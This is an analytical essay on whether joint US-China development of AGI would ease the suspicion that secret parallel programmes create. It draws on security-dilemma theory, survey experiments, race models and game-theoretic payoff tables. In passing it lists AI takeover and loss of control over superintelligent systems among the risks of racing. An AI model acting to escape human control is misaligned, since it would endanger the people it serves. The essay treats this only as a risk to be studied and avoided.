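# Suspicion between great powers and the case for developing AGI jointly

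## The question and the terms it needs

Joint development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposal for rival powers, above all the United States and China, to build very capable AI together or under shared control. Its supporters worry that separate, secret programmes make the rivals more suspicious of each other. A government that cannot see into the other side's laboratories has to guess what goes on there, and it has reason to guess pessimistically if it believes that the winner of a race to AGI could dominate the loser. Critics accept much of this but doubt the remedy, because the fear that leads a government to want a joint project may also keep it from trusting one.

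The dispute contains three claims, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

- Cooperation on advanced AI leaves rivals less suspicious of each other than classified parallel programmes would. This is a comparison. Cooperation need not produce trust for it to be true, so long as the alternative is worse.
- Taking the danger seriously breeds paranoia, which then defeats cooperation. The more firmly a government believes that whoever gets there first could disarm everyone else, the less it can afford to be wrong about a partner's honesty. This could hold even if cooperation would leave every party better off.
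- Competitors should form joint ventures. This is a recommendation, and it needs more than the comparison. A joint venture also has to do better than cheaper arrangements such as inspections, and it has to survive the suspicion that its members bring into it.

### AGI, ASI and the programmes that would build them

AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans at almost every cognitive task. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish the two in nearly the same way in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). They think ASI may follow AGI quickly, because AI systems that do AI research could each help build a better successor. In a 2023 survey they cite, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect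 AGI sooner, within a decade, and a few think it is already here.

The difference between AGI and ASI affects how much a rival should fear. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a state might benefit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case being first to build it would matter less. ASI is the clearer route to what they call a decisive military advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome a rival's forces, including its nuclear deterrent. They argue that even ASI would provide this advantage only if the jump in military capability came too fast for others to catch up or interfere, and if it destroyed the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. If either condition fails, coming second is harmful but survivable.

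Writers do not reliably distinguish AGI from ASI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China, called for a race to "AGI" in its *2024 Report to Congress*. It defined AGI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what most others call ASI.

Parallel programmes are separate national efforts to build AGI or ASI, each wholly or partly hidden from the rival by classification. Partial secrecy is probably more realistic. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could keep an ASI project secret at all, given the scale it would require. The rival would then know that the programme exists, but not how far it has got or what it is for.

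A joint project is a single development effort that more than one state owns, staffs or oversees. Which states take part matters as much as how the project is structured, because a coalition of democracies that pooled its AI work would meet this definition but do nothing to reassure China.

### Suspicion, paranoia and the security dilemma

Suspicion is the belief that a rival may be cheating or preparing harm. It may be justified, and evidence can raise or lower it. Paranoia is suspicion that reassuring evidence cannot lower, because the paranoid party sees that evidence as deception.

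Suppose two states have agreed not to train AI systems above a certain size, and one of them puts the chance that the other is cheating at 50%. Inspectors who would catch a cheat 80% of the time, and would never accuse an honest state, visit and find nothing. An honest state was certain to pass and a cheat had a 20% chance, so the probability of cheating falls to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1), or about 17%. A paranoid government reasons that a rival clever enough to cheat is clever enough to stage a clean inspection. It therefore considers a clean result as likely from a cheat as from an honest state, and its estimate stays at 50%. If it takes a spotless record as a sign of staging, its estimate rises.

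Suspicion and paranoia are harder to tell apart in real cases. If inspectors had no real chance of finding a hidden programme, a government would be right to ignore their clean result, so its failure to be reassured doesn't prove paranoia. A better test is whether any evidence the other side could feasibly supply would change the government's mind. Better inspection and more openness can reduce suspicion, but they are useless or even counterproductive against paranoia, which leaves only measures that make cheating harmless even when nobody detects it.

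Neither condition requires an aggressor. In a security dilemma, what one state does to make itself safer makes another less safe, whatever the first intends. Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues give an example in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 workshop. Americans worry about Chinese military spending on AI, and Chinese officials have grounds for the same worry, because the US government agency that funds the most AI research is DARPA, part of the Department of Defense. Each government can sincerely regard its own budget as a precaution. But if each responds to the other's budget by raising its own, both will have more to fear.

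Imprecise numbers make this worse, and the same white paper contains some. Duettmann and colleagues write that China has "severely outspent" the US government on AI, and support this by comparing $1.2 billion of American spending in 2016 with $150 billion in a Chinese five-year plan. The American figure covers a single year and excludes classified work, while the Chinese figure is a commitment spread over the plan period. China may well have been spending more, but this comparison cannot establish how much more. Duettmann and colleagues also warn that experts on both sides exaggerate, sometimes by sensationalising translations, and that the exaggerated claims reinforce each other.

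### Where the debate came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early case for collaboration in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 28*, Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group, lays out his argument. If several projects are close to success and the first stands to gain a great deal, each has a reason to cut back on safety to stay ahead. Collaboration would weaken that reason. Bostrom also expected it to slow progress, reduce the damage from conflict over the race, spread ideas about safety and divide the gains more evenly. The best time to start is early, while nobody knows who will benefit most, but few people think the matter important then. As a stopgap, he proposed a "common good principle": people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

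Bostrom also thought that an international project might need to be almost completely isolated from the world. Such a project would be open only to its members, so any state left outside would still have to guess what others were doing, as before. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, objected in the same notes that a highly secretive international effort makes less sense if building AI turns out to be a long, incremental process. One reader of the notes doubted that any party would share once it had gained an advantage. The reader thought collaboration would have to begin early and bind the parties so tightly that none could seize control by cheating.

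That doubt about trust became a main theme at the 2018 workshop on coordination between great powers, organised by the Foresight Institute, an American non-profit. The participants came mostly from AI companies, safety organisations and universities. Duettmann and colleagues reported that the closer one actor comes to AGI, the stronger the incentive for others to stop it, and that merely suspecting an actor is close is enough to create this incentive. An honest developer could not easily reassure the others, because it would struggle to prove technically that its system was safe, and rivals with different values would disagree about whether the system's goals were good.

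They also thought that AGI would be harder to watch than earlier technologies. Satellites can spot rocket sites and nuclear plants, but dangerous AI work looks much like civilian AI work, and in 2018 nobody knew how much hardware AGI would take. Six years later, Katzke and Futerman reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They expect that only well-resourced states with AI laboratories, data centres and chip plants could build ASI first, and that outsiders could readily tell such a project from civilian AI. The size of the facilities supports their view, but their claim that outsiders could tell the difference assumes that ASI comes from a dedicated project. If it grows out of ordinary commercial development, the earlier worry about distinguishing dangerous work from civilian work still applies.

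The white paper describes both benefits and risks of openness. In formal models of races, sharing the fact that one team is far ahead can reduce risk, because the leader learns that it has time to be careful. When the teams are level, detailed knowledge of each other's progress can push each to skimp a little more on safety. Duettmann and colleagues nonetheless expected the strongest practical effect of sharing information to be greater trust, though this was their judgement rather than a finding. They recommended starting with concrete, low-stakes issues to establish precedents and working relationships before harder cases arise. They cited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and the fusion project ITER as encouraging examples of cooperation, but doubted that a cooperative spirit alone would outweigh the incentives to compete.

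A second meeting followed in 2019. Its report, also titled *Artificial General Intelligence* and written by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, proposed partnerships between laboratories, consortia of companies and universities, and standing communities of experts that would include Chinese developers. At the time, Chinese and foreign organisations had no mechanism for reducing AI risks together. The report also recorded the main obstacle, a fear that even well-meant technical exchange could harm national security.

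The best-known case for an American lead is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". People who hold this view want a coalition of democracies to develop superintelligence first and use the lead to protect itself from authoritarian states. They think a race is inevitable and that trying to cooperate with China may be naive.

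Five months later an official body backed the idea. On 19 November 2024 the USCC sent Congress 32 recommendations, which all twelve commissioners had approved. The first was to create a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad multiyear authority to sign contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to fund those contracts. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI-related goods a "DX rating", which requires suppliers to fill a programme's orders before others.

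The recommendation does not call for a secret programme, though many readers took the comparison to the original Manhattan Project, which was secret, to imply one. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had largely left the details to the executive branch. He also compared the proposal to the Apollo programme, which was public. The Commission did call for a national race, but critics inferred the classified programme from how they think such a race would go. Their inference is fair, since a government that expects a decisive advantage has strong reason to hide how it plans to get one.

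Congress and the White House did not take the idea up at once. A month after the recommendation, Katzke and Futerman judged that the case for an ASI race had not yet much influenced military or industrial policy, and that most of Washington wanted a general technological lead over China instead. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November 2026, has a chapter on China's bid to control the "AI stack", from chips to trained models. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the Commission now wants independent security assessments of Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in sensitive uses, and proof from exporters that advanced chips sold to China do not use up capacity that America needs. That account does not mention an AGI crash programme among the AI proposals. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent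 on racing to superintelligence.

### Four things that people call cooperation

Supporters of "cooperation on AI" can mean arrangements that have little in common.

- Talking. Officials, scientists or companies exchange views and perhaps safety findings. Nobody gives anything up except information.
- Agreed limits. States promise not to do certain things, such as training systems above a given capability or handing nuclear launch decisions to AI.
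- Inspection. Each side lets the other check that it keeps its promises. The usual word for this is verification.
- Joint development. The parties build the technology in one project and share control of it.

States can agree to limits and rely on good faith instead of inspections, or inspect each other's data centres without developing AGI together. They can also run a joint project while each keeps a private programme at home, so joint development does not remove the need for inspection.

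The aims can even be opposed. Katzke and Futerman argue for cooperation in the form of a verified agreement not to pursue ASI. Their argument relies on a model of the payoffs in which each side would rather hold back if the other does. Other writers they cite want a single international project to build ASI, or a worldwide moratorium. Successful inspection is therefore no evidence that a joint laboratory would work.

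### Less suspicion and less risk of war

Reducing suspicion between great powers does not necessarily reduce the danger of war, and that danger can also fall while suspicion stays high.

A state can be deeply suspicious and still not attack. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why fear of a rival's AI might not lead to preventive war, meaning force used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the research, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed country is an extreme step against research that looks harmless. They do not think these reasons rule out preventive war, because a government that could see an intelligence explosion under way in a rival country might accept the risk of nuclear war to stop it.

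That last case also shows how war could become more likely even as suspicion, meaning doubt about what the rival is hiding, falls. Katzke and Futerman argue that the motive for an attack is the belief that the other side is about to gain a decisive advantage, and both accurate information and rumour can produce that belief. Inspectors who truthfully report that a rival is a few months from ASI greatly reduce uncertainty, but they may also give its opponent a reason to strike. War can also start without either side suspecting a plot. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capabilities are hard to count, so two governments could each conclude that they would win.

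Even if a joint project made Washington and Beijing less suspicious of each other, showing that it made them less likely to fight would require separate evidence. An arrangement might also prevent a war without reducing their suspicion.

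## How secret parallel programmes breed suspicion

A secret programme can alarm a rival even when the state running it only wants to be safe. Suppose the United States starts a classified AGI programme because it fears that China will get there first. Chinese intelligence officers cannot see inside it, but they notice large chip orders, new power lines running to a guarded site, and well-known researchers who have stopped publishing. These signs would fit either a cautious programme years from success or a crash programme months away. If Chinese officials wrongly assume the programme is cautious, their country may lose its independence, whereas if they wrongly assume it is a crash programme, they waste money. Most officials will therefore plan for a crash programme. Abbe (2026), in a study of how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, notes that people in most cultures are biased against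 outsiders for much the same reason: mistaking an enemy for a friend can do far more harm than the opposite mistake.

China therefore expands its own programme. It hides the expansion because an open one would show the Americans what to copy or sabotage. American intelligence detects parts of it, and the officials in Washington who had warned that China was racing now have evidence. They ask for more money and tighter classification, which gives China more reason to worry than it had at the start.

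### The spiral model

Political scientists call this process a spiral. Robert Jervis gave the standard account in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. Each government knows that its own preparations are defensive and assumes that the other side knows it too. When the other side arms in response, the build-up seems unprovoked and so looks like a plan for aggression. Abbe attributes this to mirror-image bias, in which each side sees itself as benevolent and transparent, expects its good intentions to be obvious, and sees the other as untrustworthy.

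A state that overlooks how frightening its own secret programme is can greatly overestimate a rival's hostility. To use invented numbers, suppose Washington thinks there is a 30% chance that Beijing wants to dominate it and a 70% chance that Beijing only wants to be safe. Washington then discovers a hidden Chinese programme. A China bent on domination would certainly have one, and a merely frightened China facing a secret American programme would have one with a probability of, say, 90%. The discovery should therefore raise Washington's estimate of hostile intent only from 30% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9), or about 32%. But if Washington forgets that its own programme is frightening, it might put the chance that a peaceful China would have a hidden programme at only 20%. The same accurate intelligence would then raise its estimate to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 68%.

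Jervis found this mistake in the Vietnam War, in an episode that Abbe retells. During a truce in 1967, American policymakers took the presence of North Vietnamese forces in the south as evidence that Hanoi still had aggressive intentions. The United States was also sending in more troops and supplies, but the policymakers did not acknowledge that Hanoi could read this the same way.

*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) models the spiral mathematically and separates three problems that people often confuse. Mistrust is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do. Misperception is an imperfect view of what the adversary has done. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary believes, including its beliefs about one's own side. When the two sides interact repeatedly, they can gradually learn about each other, but they can also get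 trapped in spirals of conflict or cycle in and out of them.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) distinguish public misperceptions, which lead to eventual cooperation, from private ones, which lead to conflict. A false alarm may illustrate why. If both governments know that a sensor wrongly reported an attack, each can make allowances for what the other does next. If only one government saw the report and responds to it, the other sees an unprovoked hostile act. Two hidden programmes will mostly generate private misperceptions, because neither side can tell the other what it thinks it saw without revealing how it was looking.

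Jervis contrasted the spiral with another explanation for a rival's build-up, the deterrence model, in which the rival really is an aggressor and takes restraint for weakness. The two models imply opposite policies, because reassurance calms a frightened rival but encourages an aggressive one, while threats alarm the first and deter the second. A government that has found a hidden programme usually cannot tell which kind of rival it faces. I would count this uncertainty as the worst effect of secrecy, except that some rivals really are aggressors and hide their programmes too.

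The early nuclear era is the usual historical example. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1962 led to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. These cases are mixed evidence for the spiral, because North Korea invaded the South in 1950 and the Soviet missiles in Cuba were real. Better information would have removed only part of the danger.

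### Attack, defence and telling them apart

In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that whether a rivalry spirals depends largely on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defending is easier, a state can make itself safe with modest forces, and its neighbour need not match every purchase. The second is whether observers can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A state cannot invade with a fixed fortress, so building one shows something about its intentions.

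Suspicion is worst when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A peaceful state then has to acquire the same weapons as an aggressor, and quickly. If attack has the advantage but observers can tell the difference, a peaceful state can at least show that it is peaceful by not building offensive weapons. If defence has the advantage but the preparations look alike, states will still worry, but they have time to wait and see.

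Nobody has settled where AI falls on the first variable. Rendall and colleagues collect the arguments that it favours the attacker. AI might help states or small groups invent new biological weapons. It might also find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which survive a first strike today because the attacker does not know where they are. A leak-proof missile defence would also favour the attacker, because a state that could stop retaliation would be free to strike first.

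The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts the most alarming of these possibilities, that AGI could provide a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defence. Both tasks are enormously complex, and no state could rehearse them under real conditions. A rival could also counter them cheaply with decoys, randomised movements, systems cut off from any network, and other ways of delivering a warhead. Some writers whom Rendall and colleagues cite add that espionage would soon wipe out any lead.

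Fearon's case is strong for AI that falls well short of superintelligence, since nuclear states can already take the countermeasures he describes. It is harder to assess for ASI, whose abilities are unknown by definition. Even if he is right, the spiral may continue, because governments may not believe him. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whatever it can really do. A government that wrongly believes its deterrent is about to fail will behave as if attack had the advantage. The next section considers whether it might even launch a preventive attack.

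AI does badly on the second variable, because the same model that finds flaws in a country's own software can find them in a rival's. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. To tell them apart, an outsider would have to look closely at a state's military and economic secrets. Kreps adds that the important progress is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, where there is nothing like a missile to count. Commercial developers also do much of the most advanced work, on timetables that may differ from their government's, so a rival can mistake a company's decision for national policy.

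A large data centre looks the same whether its owner wants to deter an attack or launch one, even if a dedicated ASI project would stand out from civilian AI, as Katzke and Futerman expect.

The two countries may not even distinguish nuclear from conventional forces in the same way. Abbe notes that Western scholars have largely treated the two as independent, while Chinese strategy increasingly integrates them, and that this difference has fed the arms race. If Washington treats a military AI system as a conventional tool and Beijing sees it as part of the nuclear balance, American reassurances about the system may not address China's concerns.

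### When evidence stops counting

The spiral described so far leaves room for repair, because a visible concession by one side should lower the other's estimate of the threat. In *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), the political scientist Ole Holsti showed how that repair can fail. He studied the public statements of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, and coded whether they described the Soviet Union as hostile or friendly in its conduct, strong or weak, succeeding or failing in its policies, and good or bad in general.

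When Dulles saw less hostility in Soviet conduct, he also tended to see more weakness and failure, and his general opinion of the Soviet Union stayed bad. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, he put this down to economic need and suggested that the men might end up making more powerful weapons. He attributed hostile acts to the Soviet leaders' character and friendly ones to pressure on them. Scholars call this an inherent bad faith model of an adversary. It is close to the definition of paranoia given earlier, since it is hard to think of anything Moscow could have done that Dulles would have counted in its favour.

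Holsti's study is limited by its reliance on public statements, since a secretary of state trying to hold an alliance together has reason to play down an enemy's concessions whatever he thinks privately. Dulles may also have been partly right about the Soviet economy. But attributing concessions to weakness can be right on one occasion and still do harm if an official does it every time. An American official who did this with China would take any Chinese offer to slow AI development as proof that Chinese laboratories were falling behind, and would conclude that the United States should speed up.

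Advisers do not reliably correct such beliefs. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer and his co-authors tested this in large experiments with groups. In one, published in 2025, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when they received new information. In three others, published in 2022, groups were as prone as individuals to biases that favour hawkish choices, and diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones. One of these biases was reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it.

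There is some evidence that this rigidity is partly Western. Abbe describes an experiment that researchers began in 1965, with American defence funding, on refugees from mainland China in Hong Kong. They rewarded people for recording a speech predicting that rice rations would fall, giving some a Chinese lantern and others a radio worth ten times as much. Americans in such experiments shift their own beliefs further after a small reward, apparently because they need to justify having said something for so little. In Hong Kong the size of the reward made no difference. Abbe also reports that Americans tend to explain behaviour by character, while East Asian observers pay more attention to circumstances. Someone who considers circumstances should be quicker to notice that a rival's secret programme might be a reaction.

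This is weak evidence. Refugees and students are not officials, and Abbe cites a later comparison of Americans and Chinese on twelve cognitive tasks that found very few differences. Direct tests of how the two publics see each other's military moves also suggest the opposite.

### Experiments in China and the United States

*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, published in 2024 by Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek, is the best-known of these tests. They ran a paired survey experiment on members of the public in both countries to measure how far people fail to see that a move they regard as defensive looks threatening to the other side. They also examined what happens when people take the other side's perspective, the remedy that scholars of the spiral have most often recommended.

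They found the kind of thinking Jervis described in both countries, and more of it among the Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective significantly changed which policies people preferred, but it often moved them towards escalation. A plausible reason is that people imagine the rival's perspective using the beliefs they already hold about it. Someone who thinks the rival is frightened will imagine its fear and want to ease it, while someone who thinks it is predatory will imagine its plans and want to act first.

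Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested a wider range of remedies. In parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, they prompted respondents to consider four things that theorists expect to reduce alarm: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, and the fact that the security dilemma affects both sides. None of the prompts easily lowered respondents' sense of threat.

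This is evidence against the hope that explaining the spiral will stop it. It is weaker evidence against building defensive weapons that plainly differ from offensive ones, or letting inspectors in, because these are much larger interventions than asking someone to think about the difference. The evidence is also limited because the respondents were ordinary citizens, who do not read intelligence reports or decide what to classify, but this matters less than one might expect. In a 2022 analysis of 162 paired experimental treatments, given to political elites and to ordinary people, Kertzer found that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions.

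If research on power and threat perception carries over to AI, a country that pulls ahead may become more suspicious of its rival just as it gains the means to act on its suspicion. *The Damocles Delusion*, a study of how feeling powerful affects the perception of threat, found that among Russian elites, a sense of Russian power predicted perceived threat more consistently than competing explanations did. In an experiment on Americans, rising power increased the perception of threat compared with declining power. American diplomatic documents from the Cold War showed a similar link between a sense of American power and perceived threats from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. These findings give a reason to doubt that a comfortable margin would give the leader room to be careful, as assumed in *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay series that made the case for an American lead.

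### Whether openness helps

Kreps argues that openness about AGI development could counter the spiral of suspicion that secrecy starts. On this argument, the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when every state expects something transformative and none knows how close the others are. Kreps would shorten that period by developing AGI faster and more openly. Developers would publish evaluations and reveal roughly how much computing power they use, so that other governments could follow their progress, but they could keep their code and training data private.

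Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger, because fierce competition leads developers to cut corners. He points out that AI companies used to hold some new models back for many months, and that by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. Kreps also concedes that the openness half of the proposal may put a state at a disadvantage if it discloses its progress and the other does not, so each has a reason to let the other go first.

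Openness on both sides could also do harm, a risk that the 2018 white paper mentioned for closely matched teams. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed this risk in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a mathematical model of a race to build AI. Each team in the model has some level of capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins. The less safety the winner chose, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

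A version with two teams shows the role of information. Each team's capability is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and its safety also ranges from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (no risk). A team's progress is its capability minus its safety. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing or causing a disaster is worth 0.

Suppose first that neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both settle on a safety level of 0.5. Each wins half the time, and half of those wins are safe, so each has a 25% chance of a safe win. A team that cut its safety to 0.4 would win 59.5% of the time, but only 40% of those wins would be safe, so its chance of a safe win would fall to 23.8%. Raising safety to 0.6 would also lower that chance. Both teams therefore stay at 0.5, which makes the chance of disaster 50%.

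Now suppose both teams can see both capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader stays at a safety level of 0.5, the other team can overtake it by dropping to just under 0.2, because an almost 20% chance of a safe win is better than certain defeat. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3. The other team could then catch up only by abandoning safety, which would gain it nothing. The same reasoning applies to any gap, so the winner's safety always equals its lead. The chance of disaster is therefore 20% with a lead of 0.8 and 90% with a lead of 0.1. The average lead is one third, which makes the average chance of disaster about 67%.

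Full disclosure therefore raises the average chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, compared with a case in which teams don't know even their own capability. But a government that runs a secret programme knows roughly how good its own systems are and has to guess about its rival's. In this example, teams in that position choose a safety level equal to half their own capability. The winner's capability averages two thirds, so its safety averages one third, and the average chance of disaster is again about 67%. Moving from this ordinary kind of secrecy to full disclosure doesn't change the average danger here, though it does concentrate the danger in close races.

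Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager qualify this result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They compare races in which capabilities are unknown, private or public, and allow for the possibility that the best-performing team loses. As in the white paper, disclosure calms rivals who are far apart and spurs on those who are close. Whether it is dangerous overall depends partly on how much a small lead matters in the race.

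Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that certainty can be harmful in another way. In their model, two states choose between racing to ASI and pausing. When the states are fairly sure that ASI is achievable and of who would win, the leader is tempted to race and the laggard becomes desperate. With more uncertainty, pausing is rational in a wider range of cases, because neither side can be confident that racing would succeed. Roussel and colleagues chose the amounts of uncertainty for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

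These race models show that more information does not always make a race safer, but they do not test whether openness can stop the spiral of suspicion. The spiral starts from doubt about intentions, whereas the models' players know what their rivals want and are unsure only about capabilities or the technology. A government could therefore accept every result above and still think that openness about its aims, safety measures or chain of command would calm a rival, but that publishing its exact position in the race would not.

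### How secret AI development is now

Rendall and colleagues write that AI development does not yet have the secrecy or the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They warn that racing would bring more secrecy and make public debate about the risks harder. The work on the first atomic bomb was hidden from the start, whereas AI companies announce their models, sell them worldwide and publish test results, so a Chinese official can learn a good deal about American AI by paying for a subscription.

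Subscribers learn little about models that a company has not released. Brundage notes that companies have at times held new models back for months, so the best system in a laboratory may be well ahead of the one on sale. Kreps's moderate openness relies on outsiders being able to follow progress, and therefore works only if developers also report on their unreleased models.

An outsider would also struggle to tell why a company was holding a model back. The company might consider the model too dangerous to release, or it might be helping its government win a race.

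Brundage wrote in 2025 that leading AI companies were far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their technology. If that is still true, rival governments may know more about each other's laboratories than the public does. But espionage is a poor substitute for openness, because a government that learns something reassuring from a stolen file has to wonder whether somebody planted it, and it cannot ask the other side to explain what it found.

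## How much trust cooperation needs

Suspicion can prevent two governments from cooperating only if they would cooperate without it. Some people who write about an AI race think it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government would race even if it knew the other was holding back, so more openness would change nothing. Others think it is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each would hold back if it could be sure the other would too, so suspicion is the main obstacle.

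### Two games that differ in one number

In both games, the United States and China each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race to ASI or hold back. The first number in each cell below shows how good the result is for the United States, and the second how good it is for China. Here is a trust dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
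| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each side does best by matching the other, so both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes. Both sides prefer the outcome where they both hold back, but they will race if each expects the other to.

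The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 11:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 11 |
| United States races | 11, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and get 1, though both would have gotten 10 if they had held back. Trust doesn't help, because a government that is certain its rival will hold back gets its best result by racing. An agreement would need penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating, whereas in the trust dilemma each side only needs to see that the other is complying.

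The numbers in the trust dilemma come from Katzke and Futerman, who argue that a race to ASI is a dilemma of this kind. They set the payoff for racing alone as low as 2 because they think that even the winner would be in great danger. Its rival might attack before the winner finished, and the winner might lose control of the system. If it avoided both, the few people in charge of the ASI would hold a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which could end democracy there.

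Their printed table gives the 2 to the side that holds back alone and the 0 to the side that races alone. This must be a slip, because with those numbers a state would do better to hold back no matter what its rival did, whereas they write that if one side defects, the other should too. The table above swaps the two numbers to match their text.

### The trust threshold

Suppose the United States puts the chance that China will hold back at p. Holding back is then worth 10p + 0(1 − p) to the United States, and racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, the United States should hold back even if it is 85% sure that China is cheating.

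That is remarkably little trust, and it depends heavily on the payoffs. The table below changes one number at a time.

| Change to the payoffs | Chance of the rival holding back that a state needs |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Racing alone pays 9 | 50% |
| Racing alone pays 9.9 | 91% |
| Racing alone pays 11 | No chance is high enough |
| Holding back alone pays −10 | 58% |

Two differences between payoffs produce these results. If a state races when its rival would have held back, it loses 10 − 2 = 8 in the original game. If it holds back when its rival races, it loses 1 − 0 = 1. The trust it needs is the second loss divided by the sum of the two, or 1/(1 + 8) = 1/9.

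The gap between the value of both states holding back and the value of both racing is the wrong measure of how much trust cooperation needs. Katzke and Futerman say that the necessary trust falls as this gap widens, and conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still sustain an agreement. In the original game, the gap is 9 and the necessary trust is 11%. If racing alone pays 9.9, the gap is still 9 but the necessary trust rises to 91%. If instead a race is so destructive that both racing pays −9 and holding back alone pays −10, the gap grows to 19 but the necessary trust stays at 11%. Their conclusion does follow if racing is also very dangerous for a state that races alone, which their arguments about loss of control and domestic power are meant to show.

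In another example from the same paper, cooperation requires much more trust. The United States is about to develop ASI and believes it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It goes ahead, because a 10% risk is better than a 20% risk. It would stop only if it were more than 90% sure that China would stop too, since the risk from stopping would then be below 10%. This is still a trust dilemma, because the United States would stop if it were certain that China would. A government that knows it is in a trust dilemma therefore still knows very little about how much trust it needs.

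A government also has to consider how much its rival trusts it. In the version where racing alone is worth 9, each side needs to see at least a 50% chance that the other will hold back before it will do so itself. Washington might be 60% sure that Beijing would rather hold back if the United States did, but think there is a one in five chance that Beijing would race out of fear even with that preference. It would then put the chance that China holds back at 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, and would race even though it thinks Beijing probably also prefers mutual restraint. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this problem misunderstanding.

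### Arguing from one game to the other

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) starts with the payoffs that a supporter of racing would accept and revises them in three steps.

| Stage of the argument | Racing alone | Both hold back | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
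| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers in the second row include AI takeover, misuse, preventive war and the gradual transfer of power from people to AI systems. A race would also weaken safety research. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability. Much of this research is also meant to detect when a system is too dangerous to build or release, which is of little use if a government feels unable to stop.

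The third row reflects doubts about the value of the prize. A country with the best AI might not dominate a rival whose AI is only slightly worse, and large leads may be hard to keep because the rival can steal the model or sabotage the project. The last row adds what the two sides could gain by working together on safety and lowering the risk of military escalation.

The two sides are still in a prisoner's dilemma after the dangers are counted, since racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. In the third row, racing and holding back are equally good against a rival that holds back, but racing is still better against one that races, so a state with any doubt about its rival should race. Only the last step produces a trust dilemma. It also depends on the largest assumption, because the benefits added there require cooperation that works, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not assess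 how likely governments are to achieve it.

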